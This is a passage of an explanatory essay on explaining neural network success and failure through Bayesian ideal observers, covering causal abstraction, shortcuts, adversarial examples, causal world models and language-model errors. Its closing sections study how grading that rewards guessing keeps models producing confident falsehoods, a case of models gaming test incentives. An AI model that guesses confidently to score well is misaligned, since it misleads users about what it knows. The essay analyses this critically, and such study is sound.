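In four of the five models, the last layer's activations varied mainly along a direction that correlated with the Bayesian predictor's entropy. The correlation was 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own entropy had the smallest average error of the five, 0.23 bits. It was only 0.03 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had the largest error, 0.59 bits. These figures suggest that the models rely on this direction to track their uncertainty.

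Agarwal and colleagues removed a direction correlated with the model's uncertainty from five of the 24 layers of Pythia-410M, the smallest of the models. The correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match between the model's uncertainty and the Bayesian predictor's changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction improved the match. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it.

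Their paper is inconsistent about these experiments, because it reports the removal from several layers in one place and leaves it for future work in another. The result also covers only one small model. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a correlation between activations and uncertainty as evidence of a Bayesian mechanism.

### Swapping states between inputs

Swapping part of a network's internal state tests more than removing it, because a swap can make the network give a particular new answer. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies that part from one run into the other, and compares the output with what the proposed algorithm predicts.

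Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin network counts heads and tails in separate groups of units. After three heads and one tail in one run, the network predicts a 4/6 chance of heads. After one head and two tails in another, it predicts 2/5. If the experimenter copies only the "heads" units from the second run into the first, the network should behave as if it had seen one head and one tail, and predict 1/2. Neither original run gives that prediction, so the result would be hard to explain unless those units held the count of heads.

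Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a general account of computation on tests like this. They treat the network L and the algorithm H as systems of causes in which an experimenter can set variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

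Here ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same values as making the translated intervention on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects, in which the solver must decide whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). One algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network they built by hand, two hidden units handle each pair. For inputs x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, one unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. The two outputs are equal only when the objects are the same.

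Suppose the two items in the first pair match and the two in the second pair differ, so the right answer is "no". If an experimenter replaces the values of the first pair's units with those from a run in which that pair's items differed, the answer should change to "yes", even though the input hasn't changed.

Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. In earlier work on a network that had learned this puzzle, Geiger and others found no separate group of units for each comparison. They found the two comparisons only after rotating the axes used to describe the activations, so that each comparison corresponded to a combination of many units.

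Geiger and colleagues also use three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe can establish only the first. A swap tests the others as well, because it gives the state a value that is wrong for the current input and shows whether the output changes accordingly.

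### Why the mapping needs limits

A causal abstraction depends on how we translate the network's states, and a flexible enough translation can make almost any claim true. The running-average coin program stores a prediction p and the number of flips n, not separate counts of heads and tails. But we can calculate the number of heads as p(n + 2) − 1, and the number of tails by subtraction. To "set heads to 1" after three heads and a tail, we would change p from 2/3 to 1/2 and n from 4 to 2. The program would then continue exactly as the counting program would after the same intervention, so under this translation it implements the counting program.

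In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved a result, discussed by Geiger and colleagues, about networks that give the right answers, are large enough, and have layers that roughly preserve differences between their inputs. For any algorithm that performs the task, some translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Without limits on the translation, the claim that a network implements Bayes' rule therefore adds almost nothing to what we know from its answers.

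Geiger and colleagues see a benefit in the theorem: each translation also provides a method for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. They admit that this method may be impossible to use. Sutter and colleagues knew that suitable translations existed, but they had difficulty finding them in experiments and could not extract them from networks with several layers.

One response is to allow only simple translations, such as the rotation in the puzzle network. This would exclude the coin lookup table. After three heads and a tail, its cells hold 1, 1, 1 and 0. If an experimenter reduces their sum from 3 to 1 by subtracting the same amount from each, they hold 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The table has no row for those values, so it can't give the answer that the counting program would.

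Allowing only linear maps could exclude real computations. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no rotation can separate the two. They knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point for those models, though they don't define what counts as computation.

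Another response is to require the proposed algorithm to predict what the network will do with new inputs. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the relations should also solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear maps to find the relevant variables inside models, and that these variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. For example, if the task is to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, one variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

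This requirement matters more for explaining reliability. A translation fitted to one set of inputs can overfit, as a network can. If it still predicts the effects of swaps on inputs not used to fit it, it has probably captured something about how the network works.

### A theorem about what must be inside

The difficulty would disappear if correct answers guaranteed that a network used a particular mechanism. Coppola (2026) claims in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* that they do for transformers that use the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

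The paper's most general theorem is that every sigmoid transformer performs belief propagation, an algorithm in which connected variables repeatedly exchange probabilities. It holds for any weights, including random ones. The proof constructs a graph from the weights so that belief propagation on the graph matches what the network does, and Coppola calls it "definitional". The theorem can't explain why some transformers are reliable, since it applies equally to those that produce nonsense.

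The uniqueness theorem is more informative. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence give a statement probabilities m₀ and m₁, starting from even odds. The ideal observer adds their log-odds, which are ln [m / (1 − m)] for each:

posterior = σ(log-odds of m₀ + log-odds of m₁)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds back into a probability. If the evidence gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, and the posterior is about 0.73. Suppose a network multiplies the two log-odds by weights w₀ and w₁ and adds a constant b before applying σ. Because σ gives different outputs for different inputs, the network is exact for all evidence only if w₀ and w₁ are 1 and b is 0. Coppola proves a similar result for the attention weights.

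This argument is sound for a network of that form, but it assumes most of the mechanism. The network has to take log-odds before combining its evidence, and the ordinary sigmoid layer that Coppola defines doesn't do this. The theorem also requires exact posteriors for every input, but trained networks only approximate them.

Coppola's experiment used a different function, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The trained transformer's probabilities were within 0.00075 of the correct ones on average, but Coppola accepts that its internal states need not correspond to the quantities in the proof. So the theorem doesn't explain the internal workings of the only network in the paper that learned this kind of inference from examples.

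Coppola checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. This check protects against mistakes in the derivation but can't show that the definitions describe real transformers. The paper is a single-author preprint and lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it.

### Whether the explanation needs internal evidence

All four coin programs are equally reliable for ten flips, and the ideal observer explains why. Their predictions equal the posterior probabilities for the collection that the coins come from, and no other predictions have a lower expected log loss. Supporting this explanation requires evidence about the coins and the predictions, but not about the programs' internal steps. Agarwal and colleagues make a similarly limited claim about their transformers. They call them Bayesian but say that the word describes the function from inputs to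 outputs.

Internal evidence can't replace the ideal observer here either. Suppose swaps prove that a network counts heads and tails and then applies (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). In the collection of fair and two-headed coins, the same network would still predict 2/3 after three heads and a tail, although the best prediction is 1/2. To explain why this rule works in one collection and not the other, we have to say how the coins' biases are distributed. A sorting network is different because a proof about its steps is enough to show that every output is correct.

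The internal evidence mainly helps us predict whether the network will keep matching the ideal. A program's predictions for the first ten flips don't show whether it will fail at the eleventh. We can predict that it will if we know it uses a lookup table covering only ten flips, and that it won't if we know it counts.

In a less artificial case, Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of their hidden Markov transformer without attention in its top two layers. On sequences of 20 steps, the training length, its average entropy error was only 0.0016 bits, and a researcher who tested nothing longer would have called it nearly ideal. At 50 steps, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 bits for the full transformer. Complete uncertainty about the next symbol corresponds to an entropy of 2.32 bits.

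## Testing whether success survives a change in the environment

Longer sequences exposed a weakness in the transformer without attention in its top layers. A researcher can also change the problem and see whether a system's answers change as the ideal observer's would. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue that this is a stronger test than comparing performance with the ideal in one set of conditions. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost as well as possible but bears little resemblance to Bayesian inference. They therefore propose "transfer criteria", under which an observer that uses a prior, a likelihood and costs should be able to do a familiar task in a new environment, or a new task in a familiar environment, without learning the task from scratch.

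### Changing one part of the problem

In the bar task, a person who switches from "A" to "B" at 11.5 cm may believe that A-bars are more common, or may consider calling an A-bar "B" the worse mistake. Suppose the experimenter announces that both mistakes now carry the same penalty. An ideal observer who considered one mistake worse would move the switch point to 11 cm on the next trial. One who believed A-bars were more common would stay at 11.5 cm until the experimenter announced that the two categories were equally common. Someone who found 11.5 cm by trial and error, without keeping track of proportions or penalties, would need feedback before moving.

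In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) ran such a test by changing the noise. Twenty-six people searched for a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots scattered around its position gave a noisy clue, and their colour showed which of two regions it was hiding in. Its position varied less in one region than in the other, which people could learn from feedback. For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots had a small or medium spread. After that, some trials used a wide spread, twice the medium one. In the less variable region, the ideal observer gives the dots a weight of 0.47 at the medium spread and 0.18 at the wide one.

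People did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the octopus's position varied more in one region than in the other. These participants relied less on the new dots, but still much more than the ideal observer would. The weights were also too high when all three spreads appeared from the start, so the novelty of the last one can't fully explain the excess weight.

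Kiryakova and colleagues describe a simpler 2014 experiment with a better result, in which Sato and Kording taught people one prior at a time. After people learned a new prior at one level of noise, they immediately adjusted their weights at another level without feedback. People may therefore use priors as separate pieces of knowledge in easy tasks and use cruder methods in complicated ones.

### The coin network in a new collection

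A network trained on the uniform collection of coins predicts a 2/3 chance of heads after three heads in four flips. Suppose the coins now come from a collection in which most are nearly fair, described by a Beta(10,10) prior. For any Beta(a, b) prior, the ideal prediction is

(heads + a) / (flips + a + b)

The uniform collection is Beta(1,1). For the new collection, the ideal prediction is 13/24, or about 0.54. The network still predicts 2/3 because its parameters are fixed, which adds 0.048 bits to its expected loss on the next flip. The error shrinks with more flips. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the network predicts 0.598, while the ideal prediction for the new collection is 0.583.

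An ideal observer for the old collection would make the same mistake if it had no information about the change, so a fair transfer test has to provide that information. The posterior program can receive it through its prior, but the coin network takes only the flips as input. The hidden Markov transformer trained by Agarwal and colleagues received a description of each new process, so it could use different probabilities for each one.

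An observer can also treat the environment as unknown. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does this for planning by using a joint belief about the current state and the environment it belongs to. A coin observer that considers the two collections equally likely would give the nearly fair one a probability of 55% after three heads and a tail, and would predict heads with a probability of 60%. One coin is weak evidence about which collection it came from, but flips from many coins would identify the collection.

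### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects could appear in other places, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned their locations rather than their shapes.

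Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Researchers usually make a test set by splitting their data at random, and such a test set can't reveal a shortcut. In the example of stars and moons, shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the training data, so a rule based on any one of them would have earned a perfect score.

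Like the weather rule for the tank pictures, all three rules are ideal for the training distribution. This explains why the network did well on familiar arrangements, but not why it used location, which also depends on the network's inductive bias. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it detects the same patterns wherever they appear.

In other cases, the shortcut is the best rule for the training data. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass. Suppose a collection of photographs is half cows and half camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The animals are small and partly hidden, so their shape indicates the right animal only 90% of the time, independently of the background. Grass then multiplies the odds of a cow by 19, but a cow-like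 shape multiplies them only by 9. The ideal observer therefore follows the background whenever the two clues conflict, so its answer always matches the background and is right for 95% of the photographs.

On a farm where every animal stands on sand, the same observer calls them all camels. If half are cows, it is right 50% of the time, while an observer that used only shape would still be right 90% of the time. A single specification explains both the success and the failure of a network that matches this ideal. More photographs of the same kind would not help, since they would only bring the network closer to it.

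Similarly, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. An ideal observer for the original hospitals would also use this rate, since it is a sensible prior for a patient there.

Networks can also fail less severely. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach the constant answer that minimizes the training loss. For the car photographs, that answer is 0.2, the prior probability of a model. This tendency may offer little protection against shortcuts, because a cow on sand, though a new combination, is made up of very familiar things.

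### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the right answer. Earlier researchers tended to treat the errors as accidents of training or of high-dimensional data.

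Suppose each of a picture's 10,000 pixels is, on average, 0.03 units brighter than the overall mean for cats and 0.03 units darker for dogs, with independent Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One pixel is almost useless for telling them apart, but the ideal observer adds up all the pixels' differences from the mean, as the tone detector did with its samples. The total averages +300 for cats and −300 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so the ideal observer is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the cat pictures by 0.06 units, their average total falls from +300 to −300. The same observer then misclassifies 99.9% of them, although each pixel has changed by only 6% of the standard deviation of its noise.

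Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function of the input x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the first of these averages is positive, and robustly useful if the second is positive too:

E[y f(x)]

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)]

Here δ is any change the attacker can make. The worst change of up to 0.06 units per pixel lowers the scaled pixel total's usefulness from 0.95 to −0.95.

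To find out whether real networks use such features, they altered the training pictures in CIFAR10. They changed each picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did well on ordinary test pictures with the correct labels. In one version, the target depended on the original class, so a network that learned from the visible object would have given systematically wrong answers on the test. The slight alterations must therefore have contained features that predict the true classes.

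Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss under the worst permitted change. This is a different specification, so it has a different ideal. If the outline identified the animal correctly 90% of the time and the attacker couldn't alter the outline, the new ideal would use only the outline. It would be right less often than the original ideal on unaltered pictures, but the attacker couldn't reduce its accuracy.

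Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment with relabelled pictures and then tried to separate the two kinds. They compared each network under attack with four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. An altered picture that also changes the other networks' answers probably exploits a feature of the data. They call an altered picture a bug of the attacked network if it has almost no effect on the others. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the alterations were very small, while larger alterations mostly exploited features.

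They also made examples to fool only one of the networks. Flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring these pictures restored the original answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples still produced the wrong answer about 95% of the time.

A second result from 2019 looks weaker after the replication. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly robust features and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues found that, at one strength of attack, such a network classified 2.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt pictures.

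The ideal observer for the training distribution can explain failures that come from exploiting features of that distribution, because an observer that used those features as well as possible would fail in the same way. It can't explain a bug that depends on one network's random initialization.

### When the right answer depends on causes

Suppose a new camera blurs the background of every car photograph. The camera doesn't affect which cars people photograph, so 20% of the new photographs show model cars, and the best probability to give each one is now 0.2. A network trained on the old photographs still gives each new one a 0.69 probability of showing a model car. If it answers "model" every time, it is right for only 20% of them.

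This answer relies on knowing that the kind of car affects how close the photographer stands, which affects the blur. If blur determined the kind of car instead, 69% of the cars would be models once every background was blurred. The counts in the original photographs fit both causal directions equally well. A network could therefore match the training distribution perfectly and still contain no information about which probability is right for the new camera.

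*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general theorem about such changes. An agent observes some variables in its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable's value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant to it, and may occur only with some probability. The agent receives a description of the shift and chooses a policy, a rule that turns its observations into a decision. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

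Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's policies are optimal for every mixture of these interventions, then in almost all environments the policies determine the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret never exceeds a small δ, the policies determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies.

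The proof uses the point at which an agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit for correctly betting whether a mouse expresses a gene. It knows that every mouse was injected and that something else switches the gene off with probability q. If 75% of injected mice normally express the gene, the probability of expression is now 0.75(1 − q). The ideal agent bets "yes" until this falls to 0.5, which happens at q = 1/3. A researcher who sees only the bets can recover the 75% by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 1/3). If the agent's regret can be up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.37, so the researcher can narrow the rate only to between 71% and 79%. The researcher can find the base rate from similar bets about uninjected mice, then compare the two rates to get the effect of the injection.

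### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires low regret over a very large set of shifts, including interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that copes only with new cameras may have learned much less. The theorem also requires that some shifts change the best decision and that the decision doesn't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment, such as a robot that moves and uses tools in a factory.

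The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to detect a change with their senses, while the agent in the theorem receives a description of it. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent without the description needs all the knowledge that an agent with it needs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own history, so whatever they learn about their current environment has to be in their memory.

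The post's other objection is more serious for anyone trying to explain a network. Researchers can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's policies even if no part of the agent uses such a model to make decisions. A table listing the best policy for each shift would contain the same information. The same problem arose with the four coin programs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for new goals in an unchanged environment. If an agent can achieve many goals that take several steps, its policy determines the approximate probability that each action leads from one state to another. For example, if an agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success on sequences of up to 101 subgoals, its choices determine a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.075. The result does not extend to an agent that pursues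 only immediate outcomes, because its choices can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. If blur and the kind of car always occur together in fixed proportions, an agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which affects the other. It needs that knowledge only when a camera or an experimenter changes one of them.

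### Networks and language models on causal problems

These theorems describe agents that adapt well but don't show that ordinary training produces them. In 2019 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many small causal systems, each with different links between its variables. A network first gathered information about a system, in some versions by choosing which variables to change, and then made a decision whose reward depended on the causal links. With their parameters fixed, the trained networks could draw causal conclusions about new systems, and they had learned to choose informative interventions. As with the coins, the new systems came from the same family as the training systems, so the experiment shows transfer to new causal links but doesn't test transfer to a new way for causes to combine.

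In 2025 Hanna Dettki and colleagues compared people and four language models on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and, when present, produces the effect with a probability of 0.8, and that nothing else produces it. If the effect occurs, the probability that the first cause is present is about 69%. Learning that the second cause is present lowers that probability to 55%, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. This is called explaining away.

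GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Claude were often closer to the norm than people were. People tend to treat the presence of one cause as evidence for the other, even when the causes are independent. But these three models still didn't fully reproduce explaining away, so a model can score close to the norm on average and still get the pattern most specific to this causal structure wrong.

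Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify "blickets", the objects that activate a detector. The models did so reliably when any one blicket could activate the detector, but did much worse when it took two together. This bias towards assuming that any one cause suffices appeared across model families, model sizes and prompts. Adults showed a similar bias, so the models may have acquired it from human text.

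A preference for the more common rule is a reasonable prior, but enough evidence should overcome it. Suppose a learner gives a 90% probability to the explanation that object A alone activates the detector, and 10% to the explanation that A and B are both needed. The detector follows the correct rule 95% of the time. It stays off for A alone and for B alone, then lights up for both together. An ideal learner now gives the second explanation a probability of 68%, and 98% after seeing the same three results again. A learner that keeps choosing the first explanation has a much stronger prior or isn't using the evidence properly. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced models' bias toward the more common rule by having them list possible explanations and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted. This suggests that part of the problem was how the models searched for explanations.

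The language models in both experiments are old, so their error rates are not a guide to current models. Changing how causes combine is still a useful test because it can distinguish a flexible learner from one with a fixed rule that is usually right.

### Which parts have to be separate

A network doesn't need to represent every part of a specification separately. If the loss function changes, only the decision rule has to change. The prior is almost as easy to correct. Suppose half of all photographed cars are now models, instead of a fifth. The prior odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so an engineer can multiply the network's odds by four. For a photograph with a blurred background, this raises the network's probability of a model from 0.69 to the correct 0.90. Both corrections require accurate probabilities, so neither works for a network that outputs only "model" or "real car".

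The camera that blurs everything is harder to deal with. Suppose a photograph has a blurred background and an oddly shaped shadow, and the shadow is an independent clue that multiplies the odds of a model by four. The old network correctly combined prior odds of 1:4 with a factor of nine for the blur and a factor of four for the shadow, and gave the photograph a 90% probability of showing a model. With the new camera, the blur is no longer evidence, so the correct probability is 50%. To correct the 90%, someone also has to know how much each clue contributed and which clues the camera affects.

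So the likelihoods and the causal links behind them must be separately adjustable, though they need not occupy separate groups of units. Freeborn argues that the variables inside trained networks often don't match the natural variables of a domain, which would make such adjustment difficult. A network could instead learn the right response to every combination of changes, but with ten possible priors, ten sets of costs and ten cameras, there would be 1,000 combinations to learn. A system that kept the three parts separate would need only 30 settings.

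## Judging language models, for which no complete specification exists

The camera that blurred every background changed one part of an otherwise complete specification, but nobody has a complete specification for the text that language models learn from. A generative model of text would have to give the probability of every passage anyone might write, which depends on what people know, what they want to say and who they are writing for. Without such a model, researchers can't derive the ideal prediction for a given prompt.

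Training still pushes a model towards that prediction, by the log-loss proof. But the prediction is ideal for continuing text as people would have written it, which is a different problem from answering questions correctly.

### When the likeliest continuation is false

Suppose 1,000 web pages contain the words "the share of the brain that people use is". On 700 of them the next words are "10 percent", which is a popular myth, and on the other 300 they are "100 percent". The ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7, and its expected log loss is 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.99 would have an expected loss of 3.23, so training on these pages would push it towards the myth. A program that always chose the most likely continuation would repeat the myth every time.

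The prompt can change the myth's probability. If 100 of the pages come from neuroscience textbooks and only five of those repeat the myth, its probability falls to 5% when the prompt reads like a textbook. The ideal predictor of text uses the prompt to infer what kind of person is writing, so its prediction can change even though the facts about the brain stay the same.

Some theories of language models define truth by the training text, which hides the problem. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a myth that the source could produce counts as a fact, and a true statement that it would never produce counts as a hallucination.

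### Predicting errors from the training problem

Researchers can reason from the training problem without solving it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the main attempt in *Embers of Autoregression*. Following Anderson, they describe the problem by its goal (predicting the next word), its environment (text from the internet) and its computational limits (those of a neural network). They predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, and better when the right answer is probable text. They also expected the probability of the input to matter, but less than that of the answer. The predictions cover tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

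Their main example is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. To decode a message, the model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

With the true likelihood, the second factor has no effect, because only one sentence could have produced the message. But a trained network's likelihoods are imprecise. Suppose a message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and the same sentence ending in "own" is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. If the model gives the enciphered message a likelihood of 0.99 under "owl" and 0.01 under "own", the odds are 10 to 0.99 in favour of "own", a probability of about 91%.

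GPT-4 did decode this sentence with "own". McCoy and colleagues changed one word in this way in each of a set of ordinary sentences, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. They also compared ordinary news sentences with sentences in which they had replaced some words and shuffled the order. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when each kind of sentence was the correct answer.

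| Task | Ordinary sentence | Shuffled sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the 13-letter cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often online. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and its accuracy was 82% and 80%, respectively. This makes it less likely that reversing an order is inherently harder for the model.

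Some mistakes fit the Bayesian argument less well. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", although "decision" is the more probable word in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues think the instructions, which mentioned a cipher, influenced the model.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found broadly the same pattern. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but less than 3% with any other shift. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method.

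An ideal decoder would score 100% on every sentence, so the argument doesn't explain the model's results by a match with the ideal. It needs the further assumption that the model's likelihoods are imprecise. The argument predicts which examples will be harder but not how much harder, so nobody could have derived 51% or 13% from it. McCoy and colleagues also concede that any system that models text would probably favour high-probability word sequences, so the experiments don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

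### Reasoning models and later systems

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had additional training to work through problems step by step before answering. The model's accuracy with the cipher still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

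The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared in the original tests, perhaps because they had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it generated far more text to form the second-letter acronyms.

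These percentages do not show how accurate the models of 2025 and 2026 are. In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues wrote that language models no longer show extreme sensitivity to wording, but that the statistics of their training text can still interfere with systematic reasoning. The comparative prediction could hold even for a newer model that decodes every message correctly, but researchers would have to test it with harder examples or by measuring the length of the model's reasoning. If the model writes and runs a program to shift the letters, the effect should mostly disappear, because the program works equally well for "owl" and "own".

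### Why a well-trained model makes things up

The myth about the brain is an error in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would make errors even if the text contained none. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, although InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what counts as one. In their opening example, a model was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates.

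Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and false ones, chosen at random from K plausible false statements. We can use the model as a classifier by accepting any statement it would generate with a probability above 1/K. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of the false statements and wrongly rejects a fraction b of the true ones, its error rate on the test is (a + b)/2.

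Each falsehood it accepts has a probability above 1/K, so the model generates these falsehoods at least a fraction a of the time. Now suppose the model is calibrated in a limited sense: it generates the accepted statements, taken together, as often as they occur in real text. It must then generate rejected statements a fraction b of the time. True statements make up very little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/K and there are far fewer of them than of false ones. Nearly all the rest are false, so

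error rate when generating ≥ a + b, approximately

This is twice the classifier's error rate. Training favours this kind of calibration because a model that gave the accepted statements too much total probability could reduce its log loss by scaling all their probabilities down.

Birthdays are especially hard to classify because they follow no pattern. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new. A calibrated model makes statements about new people about as often as the source does, but it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting each date right. So about 20% of its birthday statements should be false.

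The exact theorem is weaker for small samples. If s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of training statements and δ measures the miscalibration, then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and there is no miscalibration, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million statements and at least 8% for a million, but it guarantees no minimum error rate for 100,000.

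The theorem applies to any learning method, and Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated method can come close to the bound. The theorem therefore explains failure normatively, because even the best calibrated learner would make about this many errors with the same data. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would make none, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text. A model can also avoid errors by outputting "I don't know" whenever it is uncertain, but then it is no longer calibrated to the text, whose writers mostly knew the birthdays they mentioned.

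### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance after it has learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

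Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the others and 76 on average if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points (the paper's example gives two, which doesn't fit its formula). The model still scores 70 if it doesn't guess, but its average with guessing falls to 4.

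The same reasoning applied to the braking vehicle, where changing the penalty for a mistake changed the ideal answer. If the test doesn't penalize mistakes, a model that guesses confidently when uncertain is doing what the test rewards.

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". That is a bigger weakness for the argument about grading than for the theorem. Guessing raises a model's expected score under the scoring rules, but that fact alone doesn't show how many hallucinations developers caused by optimizing for those scores. Changing only the reward would test this directly.

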